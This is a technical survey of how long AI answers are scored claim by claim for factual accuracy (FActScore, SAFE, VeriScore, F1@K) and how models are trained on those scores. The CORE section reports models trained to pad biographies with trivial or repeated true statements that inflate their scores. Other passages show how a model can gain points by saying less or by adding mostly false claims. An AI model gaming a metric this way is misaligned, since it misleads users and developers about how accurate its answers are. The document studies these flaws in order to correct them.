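# Training language models for factual accuracy in long answers: how the score is biased and how far the gains carry over

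## How long answers are scored claim by claim, and how models are trained on the score

A large language model is a program that writes text piece by piece, choosing each piece by probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. When asked for a biography or an account of a disease, it usually writes several fluent paragraphs that mix true and false statements. Researchers call the false ones hallucinations, and the study of how often they occur in answers of this length is called long-form factuality. Since 2023, most of this research has used a second program to split each answer into short claims, check each claim against a reference source and report the share that the source supports. Developers then use that share to train models further, hoping that more of what the models write will be true.

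Long answers are rarely entirely right or entirely wrong. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) had people check biographies written by ChatGPT. The biographies contained about 35 separate pieces of information each, an average of 4.4 per sentence, and 40% of the sentences mixed pieces that Wikipedia supported with pieces that it did not. Under all-or-nothing marking, almost every such text fails, and a biography with one wrong date gets the same zero as one that is entirely made up. Adding a middle grade of "partly supported" helps little, because people disagree about when it applies.

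### From an answer to a score

Min and colleagues therefore scored a smaller unit, the atomic fact, which is a short claim containing one piece of information. Checking an answer takes three steps. First, a language model rewrites the answer as a list of these claims (claim decomposition). Next, a search tool looks in Wikipedia or on the web for passages that bear on each claim (evidence retrieval). Finally, a language model compares each claim with its passages and labels it supported or unsupported (verification).

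A biography of a fictional person might read: "Elna Marck was a Danish botanist, born in 1871. She taught at the University of Copenhagen and died in Aarhus." Suppose the only reference source is an encyclopedia article about her.

| Claim | What the article contains | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Elna Marck was Danish | The same | Supported |
| Elna Marck was a botanist | The same | Supported |
| Elna Marck's year of birth was 1871 | 1874 | Unsupported |
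| Elna Marck taught at the University of Copenhagen | The same | Supported |
| Elna Marck died in Aarhus | Nothing on her death | Unsupported |

If an answer makes five claims (T = 5) and three are supported (S = 3), its factual precision is S/T = 0.6 and its hallucination rate is 1 − S/T = 0.4. S alone serves as a measure of how detailed the answer is. A model's score is the average of S/T over its answers to many prompts. FActScore leaves out prompts that the model declined to answer.

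Marck may well have died in Aarhus, and the claim counts against the answer only because the article doesn't mention it. Min and colleagues acknowledged this limitation. They judged claims against a source that readers trust and assumed that the source does not contradict itself. They also gave every claim equal weight, so a wrong birth year lowers the score as much as a wrong profession. The score also depends on how the answer is split into claims. If "Danish botanist" were kept as one claim, the score would be 2/4. A biography that said only that Marck "was a Danish botanist" would score 2/2, because FActScore has no penalty for saying little. Min and colleagues therefore advised reporting the number of claims and the rate of refusals beside the score. Later work often combines precision and detail into a single number, F1@K.

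### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Three versions of the procedure are common in the literature. One is FActScore, which checks biographies against Wikipedia. It splits the text into claims one sentence at a time and leaves pronouns in place, so a claim may begin with "His" without naming the person. This matters little as long as every claim is checked against the article about that person. FActScore checks every claim the splitter produces. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so Min and colleagues built an automatic version in which one model splits the text, a retriever picks passages from Wikipedia, and a second model labels each claim true or false. For each of the three systems they tested, some variant of this checker came within two percentage points of the human score, but the best variant differed between systems, and verdicts on individual claims were less reliable than the average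 score.

FActScore is much better at ranking models than at measuring what portion of a text is true. Lage and Ostermann (2025), in *OpenFActScore*, rebuilt the checker with openly available models and ran it on the biographies that Min and colleagues had released. GPT-4's biographies scored 50.1% under the new checker, compared with 73.1% and 59.9% under the two original ones. Across ten models, however, the new scores correlated with the old ones at over 0.99.

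SAFE, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, checks claims against Google Search results instead of Wikipedia. A claim about "his film credits" makes a useless search query, so SAFE adds a step in which a model rewrites vague references. In another added step, a model discards claims that are irrelevant to the question. In *VERISCORE*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) tried this procedure on five texts and found that the relevance step discarded 11% of 211 claims, and that more than half of the discarded claims were relevant.

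Song and colleagues' own metric, VeriScore, also uses Google Search. It resolves vague references while splitting the answer into claims, by showing the splitter up to three sentences before the current one and one after it. It extracts only verifiable claims, meaning statements about a real-world event or state that a reliable source could confirm, and leaves out opinions, advice and fiction. Three annotators preferred VeriScore's claim lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgements. VeriScore's makers ran this comparison, but the margin is wide.

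In the same work, annotators compared 320 claims with their search results and found 55% supported and 2.8% contradicted. The rest were inconclusive, mostly because the results did not mention some part of the claim. VeriScore merges "contradicted" and "inconclusive" into one category, "unsupported", so most of the claims it counts against an answer are ones that the search results neither confirmed nor contradicted. Song and colleagues investigated 15 inconclusive claims by hand. Two were too vague to check, a full web page confirmed one, a popular science article weakly contradicted another, and eleven stayed unresolved.

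This process is slow. Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) report in *VeriFastScore* that running VeriScore on a 14-sentence answer involves, on average, 23 claims, about 60 calls to models or search engines, and 100 seconds. They trained a single small model to split answers into claims and judge them in one pass. It was 6.6 times faster, and its scores agreed well with the original's (a correlation of 0.80 across individual answers). *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still uses the full VeriScore procedure as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model.

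### Three ways to train on the score

A program's scores for a model's answers can be used to train a finished model further. The simplest method is to train the model to imitate its best-scoring answers. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) had a model write ten answers to each question, scored all ten with VeriScore, and fine-tuned the model to reproduce the one with the highest precision. They did not train it on the other nine.

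Preference tuning and reinforcement learning use the weaker answers as well. Behind much of this work stands one objective, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, took as their starting point:

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,r(x,y)-\beta\,d_\theta(x,y)\,\big],\qquad d_\theta(x,y)=\ln\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here x is a prompt, y is an answer, and θ stands for the adjustable parameters of the model in training. p_θ(y | x) is the probability that this model gives answer y to prompt x, and p_0(y | x) is the same probability for a frozen copy of the starting model. The reward r(x, y) is the answer's score, for instance S/T. 𝔼 denotes an average over the training prompts and the answers that the model currently writes, and training adjusts θ to make this average, J, as high as possible. d_θ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of an answer's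 new probability to its old one. Its average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, after which the KL penalty is named. β is a positive number, chosen by the developer, that sets how strongly the model is penalized for drifting away from the starting model.

If training has made an answer ten times as probable as before, the penalty for that answer is β times the natural logarithm of 10, or about 2.3β. With β at 0.1, the penalty is 0.23, slightly more than the 0.2 the model would gain by raising S/T from 0.6 to 0.8. Rafailov and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. A reward is accurate only for answers like those used to develop it, so a model whose answers become very different may score well with bad text. The penalty also keeps the model from producing only a few high-scoring answers.

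Their method, Direct Preference Optimization or DPO, reaches this objective without running reinforcement learning. It needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, a better one y_w and a worse one y_l, and it minimises, on average over the pairs,

$$-\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d_\theta(x,y_w)-d_\theta(x,y_l)\,]\big)$$

where d_θ is the logarithm defined above and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model raises the better answer, relative to where it started, above the worse one. The push is strongest on pairs that the model still puts in the wrong order. With a claim checker the pairs come almost free: let the model write several answers, score them, and call the higher-scoring one better. A trap lies in this, since the more accurate answer is often simply the shorter one. Chen and colleagues accepted a pair only if the two lengths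 differed by no more than about a tenth.

Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), introduced by Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) in *KTO*, trains a model on answers individually labeled desirable or undesirable, so it doesn't need preference pairs. An existing pair can be split into two training examples. The loss is based on a psychological theory of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. In tests on general dialogue and reasoning, with models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, KTO matched or beat DPO. KTO is practical for factuality training because a developer can label each answer by whether its score clears a threshold.

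DPO and KTO usually learn from a fixed set of answers. In online reinforcement learning, the current model writes new answers, the checker scores them, training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely, and the updated model writes again. The common method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. Older methods train a second model to estimate the reward to expect, while GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. If four biographies have S/T of 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, the average is 0.7, and their differences from it, called advantages, are −0.2, −0.1, +0.1 and +0.2. Training lowers the probability of the first two and raises that of the others, with a limit on how much changing a probability can improve the training objective in any one update.

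*Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards and drops the KL penalty, while Chen and colleagues subtract the average and keep the penalty. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* trains on mathematics, where a fixed rule can check the answer. A reward based on search snippets and a model's reading of them calls for more caution. It also has to be fast to compute, because the checker runs during training. Chen and colleagues cut VeriScore's running time from about two minutes per answer to under five seconds, mainly by running its steps in parallel.

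### FactTune

Preference tuning on claim scores began with FactTune, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) presented in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*. They applied it to the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama-1 and Llama-2 on two tasks, writing short biographies of 355 well-known people and answering questions about 200 medical conditions. The model wrote ten biographies of each person. The researchers scored these with FActScore, made a preference pair from every two with unequal scores, and trained the model on the pairs with DPO. A second variant used no reference source. It turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and took the share of the most common answer as the claim's score.

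On people and conditions held out from training, the FActScore variant of Llama-2 got 89.5% of its claims right in biographies and 78.3% in answers to medical questions. Llama-2-Chat, the standard chat version of the same model, got 74.8% and 63.6%. The FActScore variant's error rate was therefore 58% lower on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. The variant without a reference source fell between the two, at 84.6% and 70.4%. Newer models have long since replaced these, but the method of sampling, scoring, pairing and tuning is still used.

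Wrong claims fell from 6.4 to 2.0 per biography, but correct claims also fell, from 19.0 to 17.1. Compared with a version of Llama-2 trained only by imitation, correct claims rose from 12.2 to 17.1, so whether the biographies lost or gained correct content depends on the baseline.

Because FActScore had supplied both the training signal and the main test, Tian and colleagues also paid people to check answers from the Llama-1 models against Wikipedia. On biographies, the human score rose by 26 points and FActScore by 25. On medical questions, the human score rose by 18 points and FActScore by 27, so FActScore overstated the improvement by half. The test prompts covered new people and medical conditions but used the same two formats as the training prompts.

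A reported gain in factual precision raises two questions. The first is whether the score measures truthfulness, since it depends heavily on the splitter, the source and the length of the answer. The second is whether the gain carries over to different questions or to the model's other abilities.

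## One biography split into claims in different ways

The splitter determines how many claims an answer is divided into, so a different splitter can change S/T for the same text. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie, a Polish-born physicist, won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904" is true except for the year, which should be 1903.

| Number of claims | Claims | Supported | Factual precision |
|---|---|---|---|
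| One | The whole sentence (false) | 0 of 1 | 0% |
| Two | Curie was a Polish-born physicist; Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904 (false) | 1 of 2 | 50% |
| Four | Curie was Polish-born; Curie was a physicist; Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics; Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904 (false) | 3 of 4 | 75% |

Finer splitting raises the score here because the mistake is a detail of an otherwise true statement, but it lowers the score when the central statement is false. "Marie Curie, a physicist, won the Nobel Peace Prize in Oslo in 1904" scores 50% as two claims, one about her profession and one about the prize. As four claims it scores 25%, because the prize, the place and the year each become a separate false claim.

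### Six splitters on the same biographies

Wanner, Ebner and colleagues (2024) measured this effect on real text in *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition*. They used the biographies that Min and colleagues released, in which 12 language models each wrote about the same 500 people. They kept the text and the Wikipedia checker fixed and changed only the splitter.

Most of the splitters the researchers compared are prompts for GPT-3.5, each with an instruction and a few worked examples. They include FActScore's own prompt, a version of it with a reworded instruction, and a prompt from WiCE, a dataset for checking sentences from Wikipedia against their sources. The researchers also wrote their own prompt, based on Bertrand Russell's theory that all facts consist of very simple ones. In its worked examples, each claim gives one property of one thing or one relation between two things. Another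 prompt includes a grammatical analysis of the sentence. The last splitter, PredPatt, is a rule-based program that cuts a sentence into predicates and their arguments, which GPT-3.5 then turns into readable sentences.

| Splitter | Claims per biography | Claims that the original sentence supports | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 20.2 | 20.0 | 33.0% |
| Prompt with grammatical analysis | 28.1 | 27.1 | 33.8% |
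| FActScore prompt | 32.6 | 31.7 | 35.3% |
| Reworded FActScore prompt | 32.9 | 32.1 | 34.9% |
| PredPatt | 33.2 | 29.2 | 24.1% |
| Russell-inspired prompt | 43.5 | 42.3 | 33.0% |

The Russell-inspired prompt produced more than twice as many claims as the WiCE prompt, yet both gave an average score of 33.0%. The two opposing effects in the Curie examples probably partly cancel out over thousands of biographies. PredPatt had the lowest score and often produced nonsense. It extracted "The bachelor possessed a master's degree" from a sentence about a man's degrees, and "Rights are civil" from a mention of civil rights. Without PredPatt, the averages are within 2.3 percentage points of each other.

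Some models' scores vary more between splitters than the averages over twelve models do. GPT-4's biographies scored between 51.1% and 56.1% with the five prompts, and 35.6% with PredPatt. ChatGPT scored slightly higher than GPT-4 with PredPatt, but GPT-4 came first with every other splitter. If a paper reports a gain of three or four points over another paper's figure, the gain may therefore come from using a different splitter.

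The verifier can matter more than the splitter. Lage and Ostermann compared their own checker with the two original ones. Both originals used InstructGPT to split the text, so the 13-point gap between their scores for GPT-4's biographies comes from the verifier. Lage and Ostermann's checker scored the biographies lower still, but it changed both the splitter and the verifier, so the further drop can't be attributed to either one alone.

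### Why a higher score does not mean a better split

FActScore rises if a splitter leaves out the details that a model most often gets wrong. It falls if the splitter invents claims, because these count against the model that wrote the biography. Wanner and colleagues therefore judged splitters by a separate measure, DecompScore (third column of the table), which is the average number of claims per biography that the original sentence supports. A splitter scores higher if it covers the whole sentence and divides it finely, and invented claims add nothing to its score. By this standard their own prompt is the best of the six, and its 33.0% is a more trustworthy estimate than the 35.3% from FActScore's prompt.

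That conclusion depends on treating more supported claims as better, and DecompScore has no penalty for repetition. One of the sentences that Wanner and colleagues split by hand is about the mathematician John Nash's early aptitude for mathematics and the bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject that he earned in 1948 from the Carnegie Institute of Technology, now Carnegie Mellon University. FActScore's prompt and the Russell-inspired prompt each produced nine claims, all supported by the sentence, so the two tie on DecompScore. But FActScore's claims repeat earlier ones with a detail added. One is that Nash earned the two degrees, the next adds that they were from Carnegie, the next includes both of Carnegie's names, and another adds the year.

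The published splits make it possible to work out what a single mistake would cost under each method.

| Splitter | Claims | Score if only the year were wrong | Score if only the university were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| WiCE prompt | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| FActScore prompt | 9 | 89% | 67% |
| Russell-inspired prompt | 9 | 67% | 89% |
| Split by hand | 12 | 83% | 83% |

With FActScore's prompt, one claim mentions the year and three name the university as the source of the degrees. The Russell-inspired prompt does the reverse. Since all claims count equally, a detail in three claims has three times the weight of a detail in one.

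Wanner and colleagues recommended discarding every claim that the original sentence does not support. This removed 1.2 of the 43.5 claims from their own prompt and 4 of the 33.2 from PredPatt. Average scores rose by about 3 to 4 points with every splitter. PredPatt still scored lowest at 27.6%, while the others ranged from 35.6% to 38.0%, so the filter removes invented claims but does not change claim size. It also requires one more model judgement per claim. In this study, those judgements took 250 GPU hours, compared with 120 for splitting and 450 for checking against Wikipedia.

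### How small a claim should be

The worked examples for the Russell-inspired prompt split the astronaut Michael Collins's date of birth into three claims, one each for the month, day and year. One of them, "Michael Collins was born on the 31st day of a month," is as small as a claim can be, but few readers would think to look it up. The split also makes his date of birth count three times as much as his nationality. None of the automatic splitters divided the date this finely in a sentence about Alfred Hitchcock's death. They generally followed the prompt's examples more closely than its instruction. For example, FActScore's prompt and the reworded version used the same examples and produced almost the same claims.

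People also disagree about how large a single claim should be. Schmidt, Keim and Dennig (2025), in *Dissecting Atomic Facts*, wrote guidelines for splitting German administrative documents into claims and had two people apply them independently to three documents. They also gave a version of the guidelines to seven language models. Even after several revisions of the guidelines, agreement remained highly variable between two people, between two models, and between a person and a model. The annotators differed most over how finely to split sentences containing "and" or "if", and over whether to repeat a condition in every claim that depended on it. One example in the study is "The dog was brown and very tall", which could be one fact, two or more.

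Three documents is a small sample, and administrative rules contain more conditions than biographies do. Still, if careful readers can't agree on T, no automatic splitter has a correct answer to match. Schmidt and colleagues proposed a visual tool that shows different people's claims side by side, so that a team can revise its guidelines until they agree. This requires repeated rounds of human annotation, and the tool was still in development when they described it. A team whose annotators came to agree would have a consistent convention, but another team could settle on a different one.

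### How much context a claim must carry

A very short claim may no longer identify its subject. *Molecular Facts* (Gunjal and Durrett, 2024) gives the example of a biography of the Swedish footballer Ann Jansson, which states that she won a medal at the European Athletics Championships in 1986. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" is not enough, because a checker can then accept a page about a different Ann Jansson. "Ann Jansson, the Swedish footballer" is clear. Adding her date of birth and club would also identify her, but a page would then have to confirm both details before it could support the claim about the medal.

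Gunjal and Durrett proposed two criteria for what they call a molecular fact. A claim must be specific enough to have the same meaning alone as it had in the answer (decontextuality). Among all the rewordings that achieve this, the best is the one that the largest number of documents would fully support (minimality):

$$m^{*}=\arg\max_{m\in M}|E(m)|$$

Here M is the set of rewordings that can stand alone, and E(m) is the set of documents that support everything in rewording m. "Jason Martin, the rugby player" is a better rewording than "Jason Martin, the former North Queensland Cowboys player" because more documents mention his sport than his old club.

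Nobody can count all such documents, so Gunjal and Durrett had GPT-4 approximate the rule in two steps. The model first identifies the claim's subject and judges whether other people or places share the name. If they do, it picks a type of detail that would tell them apart, such as a profession or a birth year, and adds that detail to the claim. They tested this method on 726 claims from biographies of people with shared names. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and rested on a page about the right person.

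| Claims | Average length in words | Correct verdicts, all claims | Correct verdicts, unsupported claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic, unchanged | 7.6 | 68.7% | 22.4% |
| With SAFE's rewriting step | 9.9 | 73.4% | 31.9% |
| Molecular | 15.0 | 74.7% | 38.8% |
| With a simple request to add context | 15.6 | 76.2% | 33.6% |

Adding context helped under every method, but even with molecular facts, more than 60% of the unsupported claims passed the check. The simple request had the highest overall accuracy. The evidence favoring molecular facts comes from a closer reading of 25 claims, in which 52% of the molecular versions were both clear and free of needless detail, compared with 16% for the simple request and 24% for SAFE's step.

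Longer claims make it harder to locate an error. If "The album was released in 2018" becomes "The compilation album was released in 2018", a source that gives the year but does not call the album a compilation no longer supports the claim. To see how often this could happen, Gunjal and Durrett took 812 claims from ChatGPT answers and generated articles that supported everything in an answer except one detail that the rewriting had added. They judged the results themselves and found that needless detail turned a supported claim into an unsupported one in 1.7% of cases with SAFE's rewriting and 9.6% with the simple request. For a biography with 35 claims, that would be between one and three claims. Because they generated the articles to omit the detail, the rates measure how many claims are vulnerable, and real sources might leave fewer of them unsupported.

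### True claims about two people

An answer can also mix up facts about different people with the same name. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) gave the open model Llama-2-13b-chat passages from Wikipedia and asked it for a biography of Dick Hanley. The model gave one man the birth year of Dick Hanley the swimmer (1936) and the death year of another Dick Hanley, who was in American football (1970). Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so its FActScore is 100%, even though the man it describes never existed.

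Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that Wikipedia lists for more than one person, with an average of 4.6 people per name, and had several models write biographies from retrieved passages. They scored the biographies with D-FActScore, a modified version of FActScore. It groups the claims that a reader would take to be about one person, finds the Wikipedia page that best fits each group, and checks the whole group against that page alone. Human annotators applied both metrics to 100 biographies from each of three models.

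| Model | FActScore | D-FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
| Llama-2-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-2-13b (DPO) | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Llama scored higher than Tulu on FActScore but lower on D-FActScore. Llama copied sentences faithfully from the retrieved passages, which raises FActScore, but was worse at distinguishing between different people. This error differs from a bad splitter's because every claim can be well formed and true, even though the paragraph wrongly combines claims about different people.

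The repair requires a reference source with a separate page for each person. Wikipedia has this, but with web search a checker would first have to work out who each page is about. The automatic version of D-FActScore also missed about half of the problem in Llama's biographies, scoring them 86.4% where the annotators gave 78.4%. Because Chiang and Lee chose only shared names, the results do not measure how often models merge people in ordinary use. Their method also does not cover other false connections, such as their example of a sentence claiming that Tokyo has 14 million inhabitants because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both halves are true, so a claim-by-claim check would pass them.

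### Which statements can be checked

Biographies consist mostly of plain assertions, but medical advice also contains conditions, instructions, sympathy and references to the patient's own case. In *MedScore*, Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025) tested splitters on 300 replies from doctors on Reddit, which a language model had expanded with explanations and kinder wording. One reply advised that if certain tests are rare or uncommon, the patient's doctors may recommend a specialist. FActScore's prompt extracted "The tests are rare" and "The tests are uncommon," although the reply asserted neither.

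Two annotators examined every claim that the splitters extracted from three of these answers. They marked a claim as invalid if it was uncheckable, invented, redundant, missing a condition, dependent on context, or in the wrong form, such as a command.

| Splitter | Claims from three answers | Valid claims | Share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 75 | 14 | 81.3% |
| VeriScore | 10 | 9 | 10% |
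| MedScore | 39 | 28 | 28.2% |

VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims, made few mistakes but left out most of the content. It extracted no claims from 14.67% of the 300 expanded doctors' replies. In a second dataset, of health answers from Yahoo! Answers, it extracted none from 53.69%, even with VeriScore's own prompt for questions and answers. Some of those answers contain nothing to check (one consists of the word "powder"), and MedScore also extracted no claims from 10.09% of them. The doctors' replies are a fairer test because Huang and colleagues assumed that each contains at least one checkable medical statement.

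The choice of splitter affects the score far more for doctors' replies than it did for biographies. When GPT-4o judged claims from its own knowledge, the same replies scored 32% when split with FActScore's prompt, 70% with MedScore's and 82% with VeriScore's. With medical literature as the reference, the scores were 45%, 63% and 65%. Each splitter's average excluded answers from which it extracted no claims, so a splitter that skips difficult answers doesn't lose points for them.

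MedScore is a prompt with instructions against each type of invalid claim and eight medical examples that Huang and colleagues corrected by hand. It extracted twice as many valid claims as FActScore's prompt and three times as many as VeriScore, but more than a quarter of its claims were still invalid. Its main drawback is that someone has to write new instructions and examples for each field. The evidence for it is also thin, because it comes from only three annotated answers, all from the dataset used to develop the prompt.

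Their larger test, on the Yahoo! data, used existing human labels that mark which parts of an answer contain information. On average, 82% of VeriScore's claims came from those parts, compared with 65% of MedScore's and 60% of FActScore's. Huang and colleagues then gave a score of −1 to every answer that had checkable content but yielded no claims. With this penalty, VeriScore came last with 47%, and MedScore came first with 63%. A milder penalty could have left VeriScore first, so the ranking depends on how serious one considers an omission.

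### Trivial and repeated claims

A claim can be clear, checkable and true but tell the reader nothing useful. If a biography of Joe Biden repeated "Biden is a human" ten times, FActScore would give it 100%. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) showed that models can learn to exploit this. They trained a small model, Mistral-7B, to write biographies full of obvious statements, and its FActScore rose from 54.0% to 83.0%. A version that learned to repeat easy facts in different words scored 78.0%. Even GPT-2, a much older and weaker model, reached 82.2% with obvious statements.

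Core is a filter that runs between the splitter and the verifier. It gives each claim a weight and selects the set of claims with the highest total weight, on the condition that no selected claim implies another:

$$\max_{x}\sum_i w_i x_i,\qquad x_i\in\{0,1\},\qquad x_i+x_j\le 1\ \text{ if either of claims } i, j \text{ implies the other}$$

The variable x_i is 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 if it drops it. A further condition requires a set share of the kept claims to follow from their original sentences. The weight w_i measures how surprising the claim is to someone who knows only generalities:

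$$w_i=\min_{h\in H}\big[-\ln p(c_i\mid h)\big]$$

H is a list of statements that hold for almost any subject, such as "this person exists" or "this person is famous", and p is a language model's estimate of the probability of claim c_i given one of them. A claim with a probability of 0.99 has a weight of 0.01, and one with a probability of 0.001 has a weight of 6.9. In their experiments, Jiang and colleagues also dropped any claim that followed directly from the list.

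In the four-way split of the Curie sentence, "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1904" implies "Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics", so Core can keep only one of the two. The version with the year is less probable and has the greater weight, so Core keeps that false claim and drops the true one. The score falls from 75% (3 of 4) to 67% (2 of 3). If the model that judges implication also classified winning the physics prize as implying being a physicist, only two claims would remain and the score would be 50%.

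With Core in place, the scores of Mistral's obvious biographies fell from 83.0% to 36.2%, and those of its repetitive ones from 78.0% to 21.9%. The scores of its ordinary biographies fell much less, from 54.0% to 49.6%. The filter's effects were in the same direction with SAFE, and on texts about culture, geography and medicine. But ordinary medical answers lost 12 points, falling from 83.4% to 71.3%. Jiang and colleagues had no human scores to compare with, so their results show that Core resists two tricks, but not whether its scores are closer to the truth. They also warned that other tricks may still work, and that the filter is only as good as the models that judge implication and probability.

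Huang and colleagues tried Core on MedScore's claims. In the three annotated answers, it removed both redundant claims, but it also cut the valid claims from 28 to 19, while invalid ones fell only from 11 to 7. Core was built to remove repetition and trivia, so it left most of the uncheckable claims in place, as expected, but losing a third of the valid claims is a serious drawback. Like FActScore, Core doesn't penalize answers that say little.

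## Combining accuracy with length in one number

Factual precision doesn't measure how much information an answer contains, so a model trained on it alone can raise its score by writing less. An answer with a single true claim scores 100%, while a biography with 38 true claims out of 40 scores 95%.

The FActScore paper defines the score without any penalty for short answers, but the software package that Min and colleagues released applies one by default. In the code, which Min (2023) published, an answer with fewer than ten claims scores

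$$\frac{S}{T}\cdot e^{\,1-10/T}$$

and an answer with ten or more scores S/T as before. A single true claim scores 0.0001, five true claims score 0.37, and eight score 0.78. Ten claims correspond to about two sentences. Users can change the threshold or turn the penalty off.

Min and colleagues expected the length penalty to leave rankings unchanged unless some model always writes very short answers. The script that reproduces the paper's published scores omits the penalty, while the package returns scores both with and without it. Two papers that report a "FActScore" for a model that writes short answers may therefore have used different formulas.

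Adding false claims can also raise the score, because the penalty depends on T, which includes them. An answer with five true claims scores 0.37, but adding five false ones brings it up to the threshold and raises its score to 0.50. The code also leaves answers with no claims out of the average, so a refusal doesn't lower a model's average, while an answer with a single true claim scores almost zero.

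### F1@K

Wei and colleagues proposed a more general remedy in 2024, in the paper that introduced SAFE. The same paper introduced LongFact, a benchmark of 2,280 questions on 38 topics. GPT-4 wrote the questions, which call for answers of several paragraphs. The remedy is to choose a number K of supported claims that a complete answer should contain, and to measure recall as progress towards it. Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues (2026), in *FACTCORRECTOR*, a study of how to correct errors in finished answers, give the definition as

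$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\!\Big(\frac{S}{K},\,1\Big),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

with a score of zero if no claim is supported. The last expression is the harmonic mean, which stays low if either of its two parts is low. With K at 64, a single true claim has a precision of 1 and a recall of about 0.016. The ordinary average of the two would be 0.51, but F1@K is 0.03.

Suppose answer A makes 20 claims, all true, and answer B makes 80, of which 60 are true.

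| | Precision | Recall at K = 64 | F1@64 | Recall at K = 20 | F1@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A (20 of 20) | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Answer B (60 of 80) | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.86 |

A has the higher F1@K at K = 20 and B has a much higher one at K = 64, with the order changing between K = 26 and K = 27. Someone who wants a short, reliable summary would prefer A, and someone who will check every statement anyway might prefer B. The choice of K determines which of these preferences the ranking matches.

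### How the choice of K changes the ranking

*Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) reports that Wei and colleagues set K to the median number of claims in answers from a collection of models. VeriScore also uses a median, computed separately for each dataset, as do Carnerero-Cano and colleagues.

With K at the median, F1@K has a simple interpretation. As long as an answer has no more than K supported claims, the formula reduces to

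$$F_1@K=\frac{2S}{T+K}$$

If an answer has exactly K claims, its score equals its factual precision, S/T. The score is below precision for shorter answers and above it for longer ones. The metric therefore treats the typical length of models' answers as the right length, although models may all write too much or too little.

The median also depends on which models are in the collection. If researchers add several models that write long answers, K rises, and the F1@K of shorter answers falls even though those answers haven't changed. A reproduction of five training methods on one benchmark has measured such a shift. K also depends on the splitter that produced the claims, so researchers who take K from one paper and the splitter from another may overstate or understate every answer's recall.

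The biographies that Min and colleagues released show how much K can change a ranking of real models. The table computes F1@K from each model's average number of claims and average FActScore. The first value of K is the threshold in the FActScore package. The second, 29, is the average number of claims in the human-written biographies that Min and colleagues scored for comparison.

| Model | Claims per biography | FActScore | F1@10 | F1@29 |
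|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 17.1 | 55.6% | 0.70 | 0.41 |
| InstructGPT | 27.7 | 52.8% | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Vicuna 13B | 50.9 | 46.6% | 0.64 | 0.59 |

The models rank in opposite orders in the two right-hand columns. These values are approximate because they treat each model's average biography as a single answer. They also exclude refusals, which made up 23% of Vicuna's responses and none of Alpaca's.

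### Adding claims below and above K

Below K, a model can raise its F1@K by adding claims that are mostly false. Suppose it adds n claims to an answer, of which a are true. The score becomes 2(S + a)/(T + n + K), which is higher than before whenever

$$\frac{a}{n}>\frac{S}{T+K}=\frac{F_1@K}{2}$$

New claims raise the score if the fraction of them that is true is more than half the current score. At K = 64, answer A scores 0.48, so its break-even point is 24%. Adding 40 claims to A, only 10 of them true, lowers its precision from 100% to 50% but raises its F1@64 slightly, from 0.476 to 0.484. F1@K cannot exceed 1, so the break-even point cannot exceed 50%. Below K, any addition that is more often right than wrong therefore improves the score, even if precision falls as the answer grows, as it usually does.

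Once an answer contains K true claims, recall is full and the score depends only on precision. Adding more true claims then raises the score only if the answer also contains false ones. At K = 64, an answer with 64 true claims out of 80 scores 0.89, and so does an answer with 640 out of 800, although the first contains 16 false claims and the second contains 160.

This trade-off appears in Chen and colleagues' VeriScore comparison of two related models, Qwen 2.5 32B and QwQ 32B, on 250 LongFact questions. QwQ is a reasoning model that writes out a long chain of thought before answering. Qwen had a precision of 73.6% and averaged 33.8 supported claims per answer, while QwQ had a precision of 56.7% and averaged 42.8. These averages imply about 12 unsupported claims per answer for Qwen and 33 for QwQ. At K = 64, both models would have an F1@K of about 0.61, so nine more supported claims would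 make up for about 21 more unsupported ones. Qwen would score higher with a smaller K, and QwQ would score higher with a K above about 65.

When one model has both higher precision and more supported claims, the choice of K doesn't change which model ranks higher. On the same questions, DeepSeek-V3 had a precision of 75.0% with 43.1 supported claims, and the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had 65.3% with 42.1, so V3 ranks higher for any K.

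### Reporting the number of claims separately

Chen and colleagues rejected K for their own evaluation. They objected that the median number of claims in a dataset is a poor estimate of how many claims a complete answer should contain, and called it a "semi-arbitrary" constant. They also pointed out that recall calculated as S/K can exceed 1. The cap in the formula above prevents this, but the first objection still applies. LongFact asks about many subjects, and using a single K means expecting as much detail on a narrow subject as on a broad one.

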